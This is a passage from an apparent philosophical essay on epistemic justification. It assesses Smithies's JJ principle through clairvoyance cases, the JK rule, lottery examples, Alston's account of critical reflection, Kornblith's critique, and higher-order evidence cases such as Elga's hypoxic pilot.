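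William Alston suspected that by this point the dispute is partly about words. Norman's belief has the valuable feature of coming from a reliable source, but lacks another valuable feature. Smithies agrees that the label doesn't matter, but thinks a real question remains about which property matters in assessing beliefs, and why.

Externalists can also explain the intuition about Norman without an access requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later proposal of Goldman's, on which we judge beliefs by mental lists of approved and disapproved processes. Norman's clairvoyance sounds like extrasensory perception, which most people disapprove of, so we call his belief unjustified even after being told that the process is reliable. Jack Lyons instead thinks that a belief not inferred from others is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning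 and innate constraints, as vision does. Norman's belief seems to fail this condition because we naturally imagine that he acquired his power suddenly, perhaps from radioactive waste or brain surgery. It is difficult to test this explanation against JJ, because someone who had grown up with the power would normally also have a track record as evidence of its reliability.

### Doubt about the source and doubt about the President

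Norman's case is hard to use in support of JJ, mainly because he also lacks ordinary evidence about the President. In the version with the coin, Norman knows how his belief came about, so we can calculate the probability that the President is in New York. The probability that his belief is true is 0.99 if the coin landed heads and 0.02 if it landed tails. The overall probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.505. This is far below a threshold of 0.85, so Norman lacks justification on the threshold view. The calculation doesn't use any premise about whether he has justification to believe that he is justified. His doubts about the source of his belief are already a reason to doubt that the President is in New York.

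An evidentialist who rejects JJ can still hold that BonJour's original Norman is unjustified because no evidence supports his belief, whether or not people can always tell from their evidence how much it supports. Maud is in a worse position, since she has no evidence for her belief and good evidence against its source. *The No Defeater Clause* (Graf 2025) defends a clause about higher-order evidence that lets evidentialists respect intuitions about defeat. With such a clause, they can judge Maud's belief unjustified without requiring every justified believer to have evidence about their own justification.

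At most, then, the clairvoyant cases support the claim that you shouldn't believe something when your evidence indicates that you lack justification for it. They do count against the view that reliability is enough for justification, but many philosophers who reject that view also reject JJ. To test positive self-intimation, we would instead need a case in which someone has strong ordinary evidence for p, but their evidence leaves open whether this support is strong enough to justify believing p.

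## The argument from the aim of knowledge

Smithies has another argument for positive self-intimation (Jp → JJp), which doesn't depend on judgments about clairvoyants. It starts from the idea that belief aims at knowledge. If you believe that it will rain and are right only by luck, your belief is true but still falls short. On this view, it falls short because you didn't know that it would rain.

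### Why knowledge and not just truth?

Alexander Bird compares belief to archery. Knowledge is the bull's-eye, a justified belief that isn't knowledge is a well-aimed arrow blown off course by the wind, and an unjustified belief is a badly aimed arrow. He argues for this picture by elimination, in an argument that McGlynn (2012) quotes and criticizes in *Justification as 'Would-Be' Knowledge*. Truth can't be the whole aim of belief, because we rightly criticize people whose beliefs are true by accident, such as a self-deceiver who happens to be right. Truth and justification together aren't enough either. In a case that McGlynn adapts from Bertrand Russell, Ashley looks at her watch, which has always been reliable, and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the watch stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet she doesn't know the time. Bird concludes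 that the best explanation is that belief aims at knowledge.

McGlynn replies that we can criticize something for reasons unrelated to its basic aim. An assertion can be rude, but nobody thinks that avoiding rudeness is part of what it is to assert something. Likewise, even if belief aims only at truth, we could still criticize the self-deceiver for how he formed his belief.

Bird's conclusion gets some indirect support from the way people talk. If you say that John is in his office, a listener can ask "How do you know?", although you never mentioned knowledge. If someone asks you whether John is in his office, "I don't know" is a natural answer, although the question was about John. Williamson explains such exchanges by the rule that you must assert only what you know, and the same rule may govern belief if belief is a kind of inner assertion. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's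 *Knowledge Norms* describes a weaker rule, due to Ram Neta, that you must assert only what you justifiably believe you know. Neta's rule explains much of the same evidence, and people can assert falsehoods without breaking it.

### The JK rule

The simplest way to apply the aim to justification is to forbid any belief that isn't knowledge. Littlejohn (2018) lists this among the norms that objectivists defend in *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology*. Jonathan Sutton even identifies justified belief with knowledge, which would imply that no false belief is justified. Kelp rejects Sutton's thesis in *Not Without Justification*.

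Most epistemologists find that hard to accept because of what Littlejohn, in *Knowledge and Normativity*, calls the Subtraction Argument. The argument starts with someone who knows that it is raining. If her belief were false but all her supporting reasons were the same, perhaps because a demon was deceiving her, it seems that it would be just as permissible for her to believe that it is raining.

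Smithies accepts that false beliefs can be justified. In *The Normative Role of Knowledge* (2012), he connects justification to knowledge in a less direct way, with the JK rule:

You have justification to believe p if and only if you have justification to believe that you are in a position to know p.

Being in a position to know p means, roughly, that you would know p if you believed it on the basis of your evidence. If we write K for this condition, the rule is Jp ↔ JKp.

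Ashley satisfies the rule. She has justification to believe that it is two o'clock and, since she has every reason to trust her watch, justification to believe that she is in a position to know this, although she isn't. If the watch had stopped at some other time, she would also be wrong about the time, but she would still satisfy the rule. A false but justified belief is therefore not a counterexample. An opponent needs a case in which someone has justification to believe p but no justification to believe that they are in a position to know p.

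One half of the rule, JKp → Jp, is almost trivial. You can only be in a position to know what is true, so justification to believe that you are in a position to know p is also justification to believe p. The substantive half is Jp → JKp, which is the half Smithies states in a 2023 précis of his book.

Michael Huemer made a related claim in 2007, which Smithies quotes with approval. Huemer says that in believing something, one is "rationally committed to taking one's belief to be knowledge." His claim is about what a person's beliefs commit them to, whereas the JK rule is about what their evidence supports. Pryor's account of rational commitment would connect the two, because it explains such commitments by what a person has justification to believe.

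It is less clear that the JK rule follows from the aim of knowledge. McGlynn notes that in 2012 Smithies used the rule as a premise to argue that belief aims at knowledge. In the précis, the aim instead supports the rule by constraining what you have justification to believe. The two claims may fit well together, but at least one needs independent support. Smithies's other argument for the aim in 2012 was that a belief is defective if you aren't in a position to know it, which McGlynn thinks is "hardly a datum".

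Someone can also aim at knowledge without having reason to think she will achieve it. In one of Williamson's models of a glance at an unmarked clock, someone knows roughly where the hand is pointing but doesn't believe that she knows it, and is aware that she lacks this further belief. Williamson calls this "self-conscious modesty" and denies that it is irrational, because she believes only what she knows. She has done everything that aiming at knowledge could require. If her evidence gives her no justification to believe that she knows, she is a counterexample to the JK rule.

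### From the JK rule to the JJ principle

If the JK rule is true, positive self-intimation follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose you have justification to believe p (Jp).
2. By the JK rule, you have justification to believe that you are in a position to know p (JKp).
3. Being in a position to know p entails having justification to believe p (Kp → Jp).
4. Justification carries over to obvious consequences.
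5. So you have justification to believe that you have justification to believe p (JJp).

Step 4 is safe even on the threshold view, because it uses only one uncertain premise.

Step 3 is the traditional view that knowledge requires justification. Littlejohn questions this view with the example of Agnes, a dog getting soaked on a walk. Agnes may well know that it is raining, but it would be odd to discuss whether she *should* believe it, since dogs don't answer to anyone for their beliefs. If justified beliefs are those you are permitted to hold, Agnes may have knowledge without justification. This doesn't trouble Smithies, because he takes justification to depend on what a creature's evidence supports, not on whether the creature can be held responsible.

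The derivation doesn't establish the other half of the JJ principle, positive infallibility (JJp → Jp). A small model shows that the JK rule doesn't guarantee it. Suppose there are three rooms, and what you have justification to believe depends on which one you are in.

| Where you are | Most specific thing you have justification to believe about where you are |
|---|---|
| Room A | You are in B or C |
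| Room B | You are in C |
| Room C | You are in C |

You have justification to believe whatever follows from the entry in the table. For simplicity, suppose also that you are in a position to know any truth you have justification to believe. The JK rule then holds for every proposition in the model. In A, for example, you have justification to believe that you are in B or C. In both B and C you would be in a position to know that you are in one of those two rooms, so in A you also have justification to believe that you are in a position to know this.

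Let p be the proposition that you are in C. You have justification to believe p in both B and C. In A, you have justification to believe that you are in B or C, so you have justification to believe that you have justification to believe p, and JJp is true. But in A you have no justification to believe p, so Jp is false.

Smithies could derive the missing half, positive infallibility, from negative self-intimation (¬Jp → J¬Jp), as Tal does. But the aim of knowledge doesn't support negative self-intimation either. When your evidence for rain is too weak, the aim might at best give you justification to believe that you aren't in a position to know that it will rain. It wouldn't follow that you have justification to believe that you lack justification to believe that it will rain, because people like Ashley have justification to believe things they aren't in a position to know. Smithies must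 therefore rely on the Moorean argument or the accessibility constraint for positive infallibility.

### Lottery tickets

The JK rule conflicts with the threshold view. Suppose you have one ticket in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and a single winner, and the draw hasn't happened yet. The probability that your ticket will lose is 0.999. But most philosophers think you aren't in a position to know that it will lose, however long the odds. If they are right and you can work this out, you have no justification to believe that you are in a position to know it. By the JK rule, you then have no justification to believe that your ticket will lose. The threshold view implies that you do have justification to believe this if the threshold is 0.85, or even 0.99.

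Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A threshold of 0.9995 gives the right result for 1,000 tickets but not for 10,000, where the probability of losing is 0.9999. Since a lottery can be as large as we like, every threshold below 1 is too low for some lottery. A threshold of 1 would rule out most ordinary justified beliefs, unless we count much of what people know about the world as part of their evidence, as Williamson does.

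Good reasons favor the JK rule here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* points out that reading the result in a newspaper can give you justification to believe that your lottery ticket lost, although newspapers sometimes print mistakes. The odds alone don't give you this justification. Knowledge would explain the difference, because you can know the result from the newspaper but not from the odds. Gilbert Harman drew a similar contrast between lotteries and eyewitness testimony.

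Martin Smith also denies that beliefs based only on lottery odds are justified. If you have justification to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and justification carries over to whatever follows from several justified beliefs together, then you have justification to believe that no ticket will win. But you know that one will. Many philosophers deny that justification carries over in this way. Smith instead rejects the claim that you have justification to believe of each ticket that it will lose.

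McGlynn defends the opposite view. He agrees that you can't know that your ticket will lose, but thinks that a high enough probability on your evidence can still justify you in believing it. In his favor, it does seem strange to treat the question as open when the odds are 999 to 1. But this isn't decisive, because you can be very confident that your ticket will lose without flatly believing it.

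Williamson has an objection to the threshold view that doesn't depend on whether we can know the results of lotteries. In the version of his lamp-in-the-fog example with 99 medium situations, if the lamp is dim, it is certain on your evidence that the lamp isn't bright, but the probability that you know this is only 1/100. The probability that the lamp isn't bright *and* you don't know that it isn't is therefore 0.99. With a threshold of 0.85, you have justification to believe "The lamp isn't bright, and I don't know that it isn't." For any threshold below 1, a model with enough situations gives the same kind of result.

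Williamson finds it implausible that anyone could have justification to believe something of the form "p, and I am not in a position to know p". The JK rule explains why nobody does. If you had justification to believe this conjunction, you would also have justification to believe that you are in a position to know it. But being in a position to know it would involve a contradiction, for the same reason that nobody can know "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining."

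Smithies can't escape Williamson's conclusion just by rejecting Williamson's account of evidence, because the lottery gives a similar result on almost any account. It is 0.999 probable that your ticket will lose, and certain or nearly certain that you aren't in a position to know that it will. It is therefore highly probable that your ticket will lose and you aren't in a position to know it, but believing this would be absurd. The accessibility constraint doesn't help either, because the belief would be no less absurd if you were certain how probable it was.

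### Probability without a threshold

In the précis, Smithies accepts both that evidential support is a kind of probability and that you have justification to believe only what you have justification to believe you are in a position to know. He doesn't discuss lotteries there. The two claims are consistent if probability measures how strongly your evidence supports a proposition but a high probability isn't enough to justify believing it. The lottery would then be a problem for the threshold view and not for the accessibility constraint. But Smithies could no longer use the threshold view to derive the JJ principle from the constraint.

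He could try replacing the threshold on Pr(p) with a threshold on Pr(Kp), so that you have justification to believe p when it is probable enough that you are in a position to know p. Suppose an eyewitness tells you that the bus was late, and the probability that this puts you in a position to know it is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, you have justification to believe that the bus was late. You don't have justification to believe that your lottery ticket will lose, because the probability that you are in a position to know this is close to 0.

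Sven Rosenkranz thinks you have justification to believe p when you are in no position to know that you are in no position to know p. He uses Pr(Kp) to measure how much justification you have. Smith, in *Review of Justification as Ignorance by Sven Rosenkranz*, objects that this gives too many beliefs the highest possible degree of justification. Suppose a text message tells you that a parcel is at your front door. If the message is genuine, you can know that the parcel is there and also know that you know it. On Rosenkranz's account, your justification is then as strong as it could be, but it would surely be stronger if you were looking at the parcel. The objection depends on Rosenkranz's view that your evidence includes everything you are in a position to know. Smithies rejects that view, so he could use the new threshold without this problem.

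But the new threshold doesn't guarantee the JK rule. Suppose it is 0.92 probable that you are in a position to know that the bus was late, but only 0.88 probable that you are in a position to know *that you are in a position to know* it. With a threshold of 0.9, you have justification to believe that the bus was late, but not that you are in a position to know it. To restore the rule, Smithies would have to require a high probability at this level too, and at every level after that.

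### The rule applied to itself

McGlynn considers the JK rule implausible and finds Martin Smith's 2012 criticism of it convincing. An opponent can challenge the rule without an intuitive counterexample, because applying it repeatedly generates the endless series of requirements (JKp, JKKp and so on) that Littlejohn attacks with his example of the page in front of your face. The rule is false if you can have justification to believe p and also justification to believe that you lack knowledge of p at some level.

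Littlejohn's example assumes you know that each level of knowledge requires a margin of exactly an inch. A defender could object that, as Williamson stresses, people don't usually know how wide their margins are. But you don't need to know the exact width. If you are sure only that each level takes at least a tenth of an inch off both ends of the range from 8 to 20 inches, no distance will be left by the sixty-first level instead of the seventh. You could then work out that you don't have sixty-one levels of knowledge.

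Smithies's usual reply to objections about human limitations is that evidence can support things we are unable to believe. This explains how you could have justification to believe a proposition with sixty-one nested clauses, but not how you could have it when you have just worked out that the proposition is false. He might say that the margins apply only to imperfect thinkers. But the limits in this example come from your eyes, and, as Williamson points out, good reasoning can't make up for bad eyesight. A perfect reasoner with the same eyesight couldn't see more precisely how far away the page is.

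Perfect access to your own mind wouldn't remove the difficulty either, because whether you are in a position to know where the page is depends partly on the page. The JK rule is therefore harder to defend than the JJ principle. If justification depends only on your experiences and beliefs, as Smithies thinks, you might always have access to it, but knowledge of the world also depends on many other things.

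One could respond by replacing the JK rule with a ban: you never have justification to believe p if you have justification to believe that you are *not* in a position to know p (J¬Kp → ¬Jp). The ban has the same result for the lottery ticket, and it also rules out justification to believe "p, and I am not in a position to know p." It doesn't generate the series, because it never requires justification to believe that you know anything. In the example of the page, you could have justification to believe that you have three levels of knowledge and that you don't have sixty-one, while your evidence leaves some of the levels in between open.

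But the ban doesn't imply positive self-intimation, because the derivation requires JKp and the ban only rules out J¬Kp. To derive the JK rule from the ban, Smithies would have to show that you can't have justification to believe "It will rain, but it is an open question whether I am in a position to know that it will." Williamson's modest observer, who knows where the hand is pointing but has no belief that she knows it, is a reason to doubt that he can show this.

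## The argument from stability under reflection

Smithies also defends the JJ principle by asking what we use the concept of justification for. He follows William Alston, who suggested in 1989 that we have the concept because we criticize beliefs, our own and other people's, and try to defend them when someone challenges them. Alston called this practice critical reflection and proposed that a justified belief is one that could survive it.

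The belief need not have gone through the test, and Alston thought it would be absurd to require that. A belief can be able to pass a test it never faces, just as a bridge can be strong enough for a truck that never crosses it.

In *Why Justification Matters*, Smithies recommends starting from the purpose of the concept of justification, partly because people disagree about cases like Norman's. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published surveys in which judgments about such cases varied with culture and social class. If we knew what justification was for, we would have some basis for deciding which judgments to keep.

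### What the ideal includes

Smithies makes several repairs to Alston's proposal. A belief could survive reflection because the believer finds a new basis for it. Suppose you believe that your neighbor steals parcels because you dislike his manner, and on reflection you remember seeing him take one. You keep the belief, but it wasn't justified before. Smithies therefore requires that the belief survive on its actual basis. People also reflect badly, giving up beliefs they should keep and keeping beliefs they should give up, so the reflection has to be ideally rational. With these changes, and extended to beliefs you don't yet hold, the proposal becomes:

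You have justification to believe p if and only if you have some basis on which you would believe p after ideal critical reflection.

In ideal reflection, you consider the information you already have, which may be incomplete or wrong, without making new observations or consulting experts. This doesn't make you omniscient. If it did, you would have justification to believe all truths and nothing else. Smithies illustrates this with a case from Gilbert Harman. You read in an early edition of the newspaper that the President has been assassinated, and conspirators then replace it with an edition that retracts the story. Your belief is justified because it would survive reflection on what you have read, but it isn't knowledge because it wouldn't survive learning the misleading information now all around you.

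In the early draft of *Why Justification Matters*, Smithies holds that everyone has justification to believe every *a priori* truth in logic, mathematics and philosophy. He also idealizes the standards used in reflection. Richard Foley had proposed that a belief is rational if it would withstand criticism by your own deepest standards. Some dogmatic and delusional beliefs count as rational on that proposal, but Smithies counts them as unjustified.

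### Two versions of the argument

The argument for the JJ principle has two premises:

1. You have justification to believe p if and only if you have some basis on which you would believe p after ideal critical reflection.
2. You have such a basis if and only if you have justification to think you have justification to believe p.
3. So you have justification to believe p if and only if you have justification to believe that you have it (Jp ↔ JJp).

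Premise 2 rests on the view that in critical reflection, you consider which beliefs you have justification to hold and then bring your beliefs into line with your conclusions. If you do this ideally, you end up believing exactly what you have justification to think you have justification to believe. Smithies reaches the negative thesis by applying the same reasoning to disbelief and withholding.

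Suppose Ana finds an unsigned letter in her late grandfather's desk. The handwriting and a remark about a fishing trip suggest that he wrote it, and this evidence is in fact good enough for her to believe that he did. But she has read conflicting advice about how far to trust similarities in handwriting. So the reasonable response is to withhold judgment about whether her evidence is good enough.

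If the JJ principle is true, nobody can be in Ana's position. She lacks justification to believe that she has justification, so by premise 2, after ideal reflection she would not believe that her grandfather wrote the letter. By premise 1, she then has no justification to believe it now, which contradicts the description of the case.

In the 2019 book, Smithies states the underlying idea in a sentence that Howell quotes: "justification is the epistemic property that makes our beliefs stable under reflection." The 2023 précis turns this into a ban: you can't have justification to believe something that you have justification to abandon upon justified reflection. For Ana, the argument would go like this:

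1. Suppose Ana's evidence supports believing that her grandfather wrote the letter, and also supports withholding on whether she has justification to believe it.
2. Justified reflection would then lead her to withhold on whether she has justification.
3. If she withholds on that, she has justification to abandon her belief about the letter.
4. Nobody has justification to believe what they have justification to abandon upon justified reflection.
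5. So Ana has no justification to believe that her grandfather wrote the letter, contrary to step 1.

An opponent will reject step 3. If Ana's evidence supports both attitudes, it still supports both after she has reflected, so why should she give up the belief? Smithies can't answer that keeping it would be akratic and therefore unjustified, because the précis offers this argument as one of three reasons for thinking that akrasia is never justified.

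The ban also yields only one direction of the JJ principle, from Jp to JJp. To get the other direction, Smithies would have to apply the ban to withholding and disbelief as well, so that you can't have justification to withhold on p if justified reflection would lead you to believe p.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

In the draft, Smithies describes ideal reflection as believing all and only the propositions you have justification to think you have justification to believe. With that description, premise 1 becomes the JJ principle, so anyone who doubts the principle has the same reason to doubt the premise.

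Smithies admits that the analysis is partly circular, since he can't say what makes reflection ideal without using the concept of justification, but he denies that this makes it trivial. He takes ideal conditions to be those in which your beliefs match your justified views about your justification. The analysis would be trivial if they were simply those in which you believe whatever you have justification to believe. As it stands, he says, it is a substantive claim that beliefs formed this way are justified. He is right, but this is the claim that JJp implies Jp, which is half of what the argument was meant to prove.

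Switching to the trivial definition only moves the problem to the other premise:

| What you believe after ideal reflection | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever you have justification to believe | Trivially true | Equivalent to the JJ principle |
| Whatever you have justification to believe that you have justification to believe | Equivalent to the JJ principle | Trivially true |

To avoid both rows, Smithies would need to describe ideal reflection without building in either answer. He could appeal to the way people reflect when they aren't rushed or distracted. But then premise 1 looks false, because even calm and careful people sometimes talk themselves out of beliefs that their evidence supports.

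So the argument shouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't already find the JJ principle plausible, but it does bring out one attraction of the principle. If we call beliefs justified to guide ourselves in examining them, it would be odd to examine them perfectly and still be unable to tell which are justified.

### Reflecting changes your evidence

Suppose you are absorbed in a film and aren't reflecting on your beliefs. You have justification to believe that you aren't reflecting. But if you started to reflect, you would stop believing this, so the analysis seems to imply that you have no justification to believe it now. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It occurs when carrying out a test would change what the test is meant to measure.

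In the draft, Smithies responds by allowing only one round of reflection, in which you consider what you have justification to believe and revise your beliefs accordingly. You could then reflect again, taking into account that you have just been reflecting, but the analysis ignores further rounds. If in the single round you consider only the evidence you had before you began, your belief that you aren't reflecting passes the test.

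This gets the right result, but it makes the ideal strange. You would finish the first round still believing that you hadn't been reflecting, and only a second round would correct the mistake. The restriction also fits badly with Smithies's later claim, in *Reflection On* (2016), that justified beliefs can withstand reflection of any finite length. He needs that claim to answer the regress objection, but the belief that you aren't reflecting can't withstand a second round.

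The published chapter has a better reply, based on Michael Smith's distinction between following your ideal self's example and following their advice. An ideally fit version of you might take the stairs to the thirtieth floor but would advise you to take the elevator. Similarly, your ideal self would believe that they were reflecting but would advise you to believe that you aren't.

This solves the problem about the film, but it doesn't help with Ana's case. Suppose it is an *a priori* matter how strongly her evidence supports the claim that her grandfather wrote the letter. Her ideal self would then know that the evidence was good enough and would advise her to believe that he wrote it. An opponent of the JJ principle can accept this advice and still say that Ana has no justification to think her evidence is good enough.

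Smithies would answer that Ana already has justification to believe every *a priori* truth, including truths about what her evidence supports, and that idealizing her only enables her to use that justification. If so, her case is impossible as described. But that conclusion comes from his view of *a priori* justification and depends very little on the connection with reflection.

### Alston's intermediate view

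Alston himself didn't accept the JJ principle. He defended a hybrid position he called internalist externalism. On this view, you must have access to the grounds of your belief, because otherwise you couldn't cite them when someone challenged you. But those grounds justify your belief because they are reliably connected with the world outside you, and you need not have access to that fact.

Suppose you hear tires on gravel and believe that a car has pulled into the drive. If someone asks why you believe it, you can mention the sound. On Alston's view, your belief is justified if sounds like that are a reliable sign of an arriving car, even if you have no justification to think they are.

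In the draft, Smithies calls this view unstable. Alston requires that you be able to defend your belief, which means offering the sound as a good enough indication that a car has arrived. If you have no justification to think the sound is good enough, you can't defend the belief, and it won't survive ideal reflection. Alston came close to making the same objection. He wrote that if he could tell what experiences he was having but not which beliefs they justified, he couldn't regulate his perceptual beliefs by whether they were justified.

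This is a good objection to Alston's combination of views, but it depends on a strict reading of "survive", on which a belief survives only if reflection shows that you have justification for it. On a more lenient reading, a belief survives as long as reflection gives you no reason to think you lack justification. You can then keep your belief about the car unless you find some reason to distrust the sound. Ana can keep her belief too, since she has found only that she can't tell whether her evidence is strong enough. The lenient reading supports negative infallibility (J¬Jp → ¬Jp), which Goldman accepted, but it doesn't support the JJ principle.

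Smithies could argue for the strict reading by pointing out that it would be odd for Ana to conclude, "He wrote this letter, but it is an open question whether I have justification to believe that he did." But this is the Moorean argument again, and it has the same difficulties. Against the strict reading, Raleigh, in a summary for the *Book Symposium* on Smithies's 2019 book, describes someone who has evidence that they are unreliable when they form beliefs about their own beliefs. It seems reasonable for this person to go on believing p while suspending judgment about whether that belief is justified.

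Smithies can say that this case concerns doxastic justification, to which he doesn't claim we have access. But Alston was talking about examining beliefs we actually hold. If ideal reflection reveals only what our evidence supports, and not whether we believe it for good reasons, it leaves out much of what people do when they examine their beliefs.

### Kornblith on the authority of reflection

Hilary Kornblith thinks justification has no essential connection with reflection. In *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*, he first objects to the authority that Smithies gives to beliefs about justification. When a belief about the world clashes with a belief about your evidence, you should sometimes give up the belief about your evidence. If you accept a theory that a brief glimpse never justifies a belief, and you have just glimpsed your brother across the street, you may do better to drop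 the theory.

Smithies can reply that ideal reflection follows only *justified* beliefs about justification, and that these beliefs never conflict with what your evidence supports. But the second claim is true only if the JJ principle is, so Smithies can't use this reply to argue for the principle.

Kornblith also holds that we reflect because we want our beliefs to be true, not because we want them to be stable. People with unreasonable standards can reach stability very easily, and reflection then just protects their mistakes from correction.

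Kornblith's 2012 book *On Reflection* reviews evidence that people are bad at detecting their own errors. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose between identical pairs of socks and strongly favored those on the right. They didn't realize this, and tended to explain their choices by citing differences in texture or color that didn't exist. Kornblith concludes that in many such cases it is "entirely useless" to ask people to introspect more carefully or think harder about where their beliefs came from.

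Smithies replies that although reflection couldn't have revealed the effect of position, it could have shown these people that they had no reason to think the socks on the right were any different. He also cites more encouraging results:

- In 1962, Gagné and Smith found that people did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, when they had to state a reason for each move.
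- In 2007, Small and colleagues counteracted the tendency to give more to one identifiable victim than to statistical victims by telling people to deliberate about their donations.
- Also in 2007, Pennebaker and Chung reported better health among people who had reflected on traumatic experiences.

These studies show that thinking things over can help, but they don't test critical reflection as Smithies defines it. You can give a reason for moving a disk without asking what you have justification to believe, and an improvement in health doesn't show that someone's beliefs became more accurate. In the sock experiment, people did try to explain their own choices, and many invented reasons.

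Smithies's argument doesn't require actual reflection to be reliable, however. He grants that people sometimes form better justified beliefs by not reflecting, and defines justification in terms of reflection that goes ideally well. On the Brains Blog, he replies to Kornblith and several other critics that we must distinguish epistemic ideals from psychological reality.

Kornblith replies that this ideal is no longer an ideal of reflection. A physicist can ignore friction when explaining how a ball rolls down a slope, because friction often makes little difference, but a physicist who ignored gravity would have nothing left to explain. Smithies removes the distractions that interfere with reflection, but he also removes the psychological processes by which people reflect. According to Kornblith, this leaves only the idea of believing as one ideally should, and it is trivial that justified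 beliefs meet that standard.

Kornblith imagines a universe in which no creature ever evolved the ability to reflect. On Smithies's view, animals there could still have justified beliefs, but we would have to explain their justification in terms of reflection that never took place.

Smithies insists that ideal reflection should still be recognizable as a version of our own reflection. The comparison with chess gives him some support, since a perfect game would still be chess. But the rules of chess define winning, so we can define perfect play without first deciding which moves are good. Smithies has no comparable way to define perfect reflection without first deciding what justification requires.

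They also disagree about why reflection is valuable. Kornblith thinks it is valuable only to the extent that it makes our beliefs more reliable. Smithies answers that even ideal reflection can't guarantee reliability, since the victim of a deceiving demon could reflect perfectly and still be wrong about almost everything. He thinks reflection matters because it makes us persons, who can be held responsible for what we believe and do. If a dog digs up your flowers, you blame its owner, because the dog can't understand the standards you would hold it to.

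This is a plausible account of why the ability to reflect matters. But Smithies agrees that dogs can have justified beliefs without being responsible for them. So the value of being a responsible person doesn't show that beliefs are justified because they would survive ideal reflection.

### Is the disagreement only about a word?

Smithies replies to critics who reject his analysis that he is committed only to the claim that we always have access to some important epistemic property, and that he reserves the word "justification" for it. Critics who accept that there is such a property but use the word for something else disagree with him only about terminology. To disagree about substance, they must argue that no important epistemic property is always accessible, as Williamson and Bergmann do.

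The fallback works against a reliabilist who thinks there are two good things a belief can have, a reliable source and the approval of ideal reflection, and who simply prefers to call the first one "justification". But we can't assume an accessible property exists just because we have a word for it. Suppose we say that a belief is "approved" when you have justification to believe that you have justification for it. Ana's belief isn't approved, but someone else's might be without their having any justification to think so, and then approval wouldn't be accessible either. We could require justification at every level, but hardly any beliefs might meet that requirement, and if so, it would be hard to argue that the property was important.

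Smithies also means more by "justification" than whatever turns out to be accessible. In the précis, he begins from the evidentialist claim that you have justification to believe whatever your total evidence supports. A critic can use the word in that sense and still disagree with him about what evidence can do, by saying that Ana's evidence supports believing that her grandfather wrote the letter but leaves open whether that support is strong enough.

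## Misleading evidence about what one's evidence supports

Opponents of the JJ principle have a better-known example than Ana's letter. It comes from Adam Elga. In Smithies's version, a solo pilot over Arizona wonders whether he has enough fuel for a detour to the Grand Canyon. He knows how much fuel he has and how far he has to fly, and he works out in his head that he has enough. Suppose he has 40 gallons, the plane flies 12 miles per gallon, and the whole trip is 420 miles. He needs 35 gallons, so he is right.

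A moment later he notices that the barometer shows a dangerously low cabin pressure for his altitude. He knows that thin air can cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. In fact the barometer is broken, the air is fine and he made no mistake, but he can't know this. Most people think he would be reckless to set off for the canyon now. The pressure reading is higher-order evidence because it bears on how well he reasoned, and not directly on how much fuel he has or needs.

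Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a case with even simpler reasoning. Someone asks you what must be true if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and you answer that Ferdinand is not a bull. You then learn that your coffee contained a drug that makes 80 percent of people get such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. In fact, you are one of the other 20 percent. Christensen thinks you should become much less confident in your answer anyway. He asks whether you would bet heavily on it, or write a prescription for a critically ill patient after similar reasoning without asking a colleague to check it.

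It would also be absurd to argue that you must be immune because your answer is right. Suppose immune people always solve the puzzle and the others solve it one time in fifty. If you could assume your answer was correct, the probability that you are immune would rise from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02), or about 0.93, even though you had learned nothing about how the drug affects you.

### Three claims that can't all be true

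After the pilot sees the pressure reading, each of these claims is plausible:

- His total evidence still supports believing that he has enough fuel.
- His total evidence also supports doubting that it supports this.
- Nobody's evidence supports believing something while doubting that the evidence supports it.

If the pilot's evidence supports both the belief about the fuel and the doubt about his evidence, it supports an akratic combination, which the last claim rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Higher-Order Evidence* surveys the responses, most of which deny one of the three claims.

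| View | What its defenders deny | What the pilot's evidence supports after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat (Richard Feldman) | That it still supports his belief about the fuel | Withholding on whether he has enough fuel |
| Steadfastness (Smithies) | That it supports doubting what it supports | Believing that he has enough fuel and that his evidence supports this |
| Level-splitting (Maria Lasonen-Aarnio) | That evidence never supports akrasia | Believing that he has enough fuel while doubting that his evidence supports this |

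Christensen's position is harder to classify. He thinks that the facts about the fuel support the pilot's conclusion as strongly as ever, but that the pilot must "bracket" them because he can't trust himself to judge them. On this view, giving up the belief is the best the pilot can do, but it still falls short of an ideal, because he then fails to believe something that follows from what he knows. Knoks develops this kind of view in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic* by dropping the assumption that requirements of rationality are strict.

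The JJ principle rules out level-splitting. If the pilot has justification to believe that he has enough fuel, he also has justification to believe that he has that justification, and so none for doubting it. A defender of JJ could still agree with Feldman that the pressure reading takes away the pilot's justification, and add that the pilot can tell that it does. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, points out that a pilot might be unsure what the fuel readings alone support but still be confident that the readings and the warning together make it only 0.5 probable that he has enough. Uncertainty about the readings alone would not threaten the JJ principle or the accessibility constraint, because both concern total evidence.

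### Does the warning weaken the evidence about the fuel?

Smithies can't accept this easy solution, because he thinks the warning leaves the evidence about the fuel exactly as strong as it was. He holds that new evidence defeats old evidence only if it makes what the old evidence supports less probable. For example, learning that a red light is shining on a wall makes it less probable that the wall is red, given that it looks red, even though the light is no evidence that the wall is some other color.

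The pressure reading doesn't lower the probability that the pilot has enough fuel. The facts he knows about the tank, the plane and the route entail that he does, so this conclusion is at least as probable as those facts taken together. If their joint probability is 0.97, the probability that he has enough fuel is at least 0.97. Hypoxia, as the example describes it, impairs reasoning but not eyesight, so he can still trust his reading of the gauges, and 40 gallons is enough for 420 miles whether or not his reasoning is impaired.

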